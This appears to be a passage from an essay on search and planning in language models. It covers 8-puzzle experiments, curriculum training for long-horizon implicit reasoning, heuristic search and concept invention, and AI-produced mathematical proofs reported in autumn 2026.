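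One can still describe a search procedure to a reasoning model and ask the model to follow it. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) did this with 50 random 8-puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8 percent when it had only the rules, 22 percent with three worked examples, and 30 percent when the examples showed a search guided by how far the tiles were from their places. The smaller GPT-5-mini did worse with either kind of example than with the rules alone.

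Schepanowski and Ling then relieved the models of most of the state tracking. A program showed the model the current board and all the legal moves, carried out the chosen move and asked for the next, up to 50 times. None of the four models solved a single puzzle. They looped or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal. The models chose badly even with a correct board, but this program only tracked the puzzle's state, whereas Tree of Thoughts would have tried several moves and compared them.

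### Training a model to look further ahead

A model that could see the right step immediately would need less search. Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained models to do this in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (2026). They used proof problems with invented words, like the one about Fae, and required the model to name the next step without writing anything else first. Training began with short lookaheads. Whenever the model got 98 percent of recent problems right, they raised the maximum lookahead by a fixed amount, one or eight in most experiments, and kept the easier problems in the mix.

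Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, learned to solve problems with lookaheads of up to 256 with 98 percent accuracy when the maximum lookahead was raised gradually during training. When it was trained on the full range from the start, its accuracy stayed at about 45 percent, roughly what guessing between two branches would give. Both methods worked for lookaheads of up to 128, but gradual training needed less computation. Training stalled at 128 when the maximum was raised by 64 at a time, and was reliable but slow when it was raised by one.

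The models in Xu and colleagues' study trained on arms of a single length. The success of gradual training is further evidence that these models had more trouble discovering a method than carrying it out.

Extra branches still made learning harder. With the same amount of training, models reached a lookahead of 128 on problems with two branches, 72 with three and 64 with four. The number of branches times the lookahead is 256, 216 and 256, so the models reached problems of roughly the same total size, however that size was divided between branches and length. Each result comes from a single training run, and the number of invented words also grew with the number of branches.

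Progress slowed as training went on. Huang, Nickell and their colleagues fitted a curve that levels off and used it to estimate the longest lookahead each model could ever learn:

| Model | Longest lookahead reached with steps of one | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 235 |

The estimated ceiling is convincing for Pythia-1.4B, which spent 42 percent of its training on the last five steps. It is less certain for the larger model, which was still far from its ceiling. Qwen3-0.6B has fewer parameters than either, but its estimated ceiling is 324, so size alone does not set the ceiling. A copy of Qwen3-0.6B that started from random values, without first learning from ordinary text, had an estimated ceiling of about 120.

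The skill carried over to some other problems. After gradual training up to a lookahead of 48, Qwen3-1.7B beat a copy trained without the gradual increase on 11 of 14 reasoning tests, by up to 14 percentage points. Nobody has yet tested whether this training makes a reasoning model write shorter searches or backtrack less.

### Narrowing the space instead of exploring it

Some critics think adding search is the wrong remedy because good reasoners explore very little. For example, a chess player who is short of time and behind on material has two pieces aimed at a pawn in front of the enemy king. The opponent can block the attack in one move, so the player must open the line immediately by moving a rook out of the way. Most squares for the rook let the opponent's queen give check first and block afterward. Only three do not, and one of those lets the opponent escape by giving up the queen.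 The player picks one of the other two, although it loses the rook, and later wins by checkmate. At each point, a requirement rules out nearly every move before the player examines any in depth.

People solve DONALD + GERALD in much the same way, and Simon and Newell called this heuristic search. On their account, a requirement that rules out moves counts as a heuristic. It is harder to explain where the requirements come from, since the player worked them out on the spot and they applied only to that position.

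In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2026) distinguishes two kinds of concept. An implicit concept changes which moves a solver tries first, as when a chess player feels that a position is dangerous. An explicit concept adds a new move.

His main example is the city of Königsberg, which had seven bridges connecting four areas of land. People wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Trying routes is a search, but each failure rules out only one route. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters an area and leaves it uses two bridges, so every area except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg all four had an odd number, so no such walk exists. Counting the areas with an odd number of bridges is a new operator rather than a better way of choosing routes, and it settles the question for every city.

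A program like Tree of Thoughts searches among the steps a language model suggests. If a problem requires a new concept, the program will fail unless the model suggests that concept, and better pruning will not help because it cannot find a move that is missing from the problem space. Asvin G., writing before AI systems had proved any deep theorems, thought that they could not come up with such concepts. In his view, a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on a problem, like those of a chess player during a game.

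A general reason to doubt that claim is that a model can write down a new definition and use it in the rest of its text without any change to the network. The results of autumn 2026 provide a better test.

### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She found the paper very badly written but said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Proofs in this area rely on codes, which are ways of writing down an answer so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. The new code was neither the "long code"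 nor the "short code" that mathematicians already had. If her reading holds up, the system created an explicit concept of the kind that Asvin G. thought was out of reach.

Other results from the autumn resemble Königsberg because they prove that something is impossible. Aaronson describes one in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), a post from the following month that also mentions AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, a famous problem about the difficulty of computing polynomials. OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 9/4. One example is enough to prove that a method this fast exists, but proving that no method is faster requires an argument that covers every possible method, since checking them one by one would never end. That argument could still be a new combination of old ideas.

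More is known about the search behind the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) published the proof in November 2026, about eighteen years after Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture. The theorem is about formulas that can be pictured as a dial wired to on-off switches. The dial always reads between 0 and 1, and each group of at most d switches adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, when all of its switches are on. The theorem guarantees that if the reading varies, at least one switch has a noticeable effect on it by itself. The minimum size of this effect depends on d and on how much the reading varies, but not on the number of switches.

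The dial stands for the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" to a question about a string of 0s and 1s, and the switches stand for the string. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining digit until no digit matters much. This is a greedy procedure, like hill climbing, and the theorem guarantees that it will not get stuck while the probability is still very uncertain. A quantum computer therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random strings with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, points out that the limit applies to the number of readings, not to total computing time.

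PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that PSI's research system, using several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. PSI then set the system to work on related open problems, and it improved the result twice while doing so. Lean gave the search a definite test of whether a solution is right, which most open-ended problems lack and which was the first of Simon's marks of a well-structured problem.

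The account leaves out most of the information needed to compare the system with Tree of Thoughts. PSI has not named the model, and Aaronson, who heard about the proof weeks before the announcement, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did not know which contributions came from the research system and which came from the model. Measuring how much the search procedure mattered would require giving the same model the same problem without the system.

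The proof gives some support to both sides. It builds on ideas that Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others had already published. Four Stanford researchers, who had proved a special case in August, studied the full proof and told PSI that it "draws on and extends several lines of work". One would expect a very good search to find a combination of known tools that specialists had missed. But the system also had to extend those tools, and the published account does not show whether it found the extensions by trying many variations or by seeing early what the proof would need.
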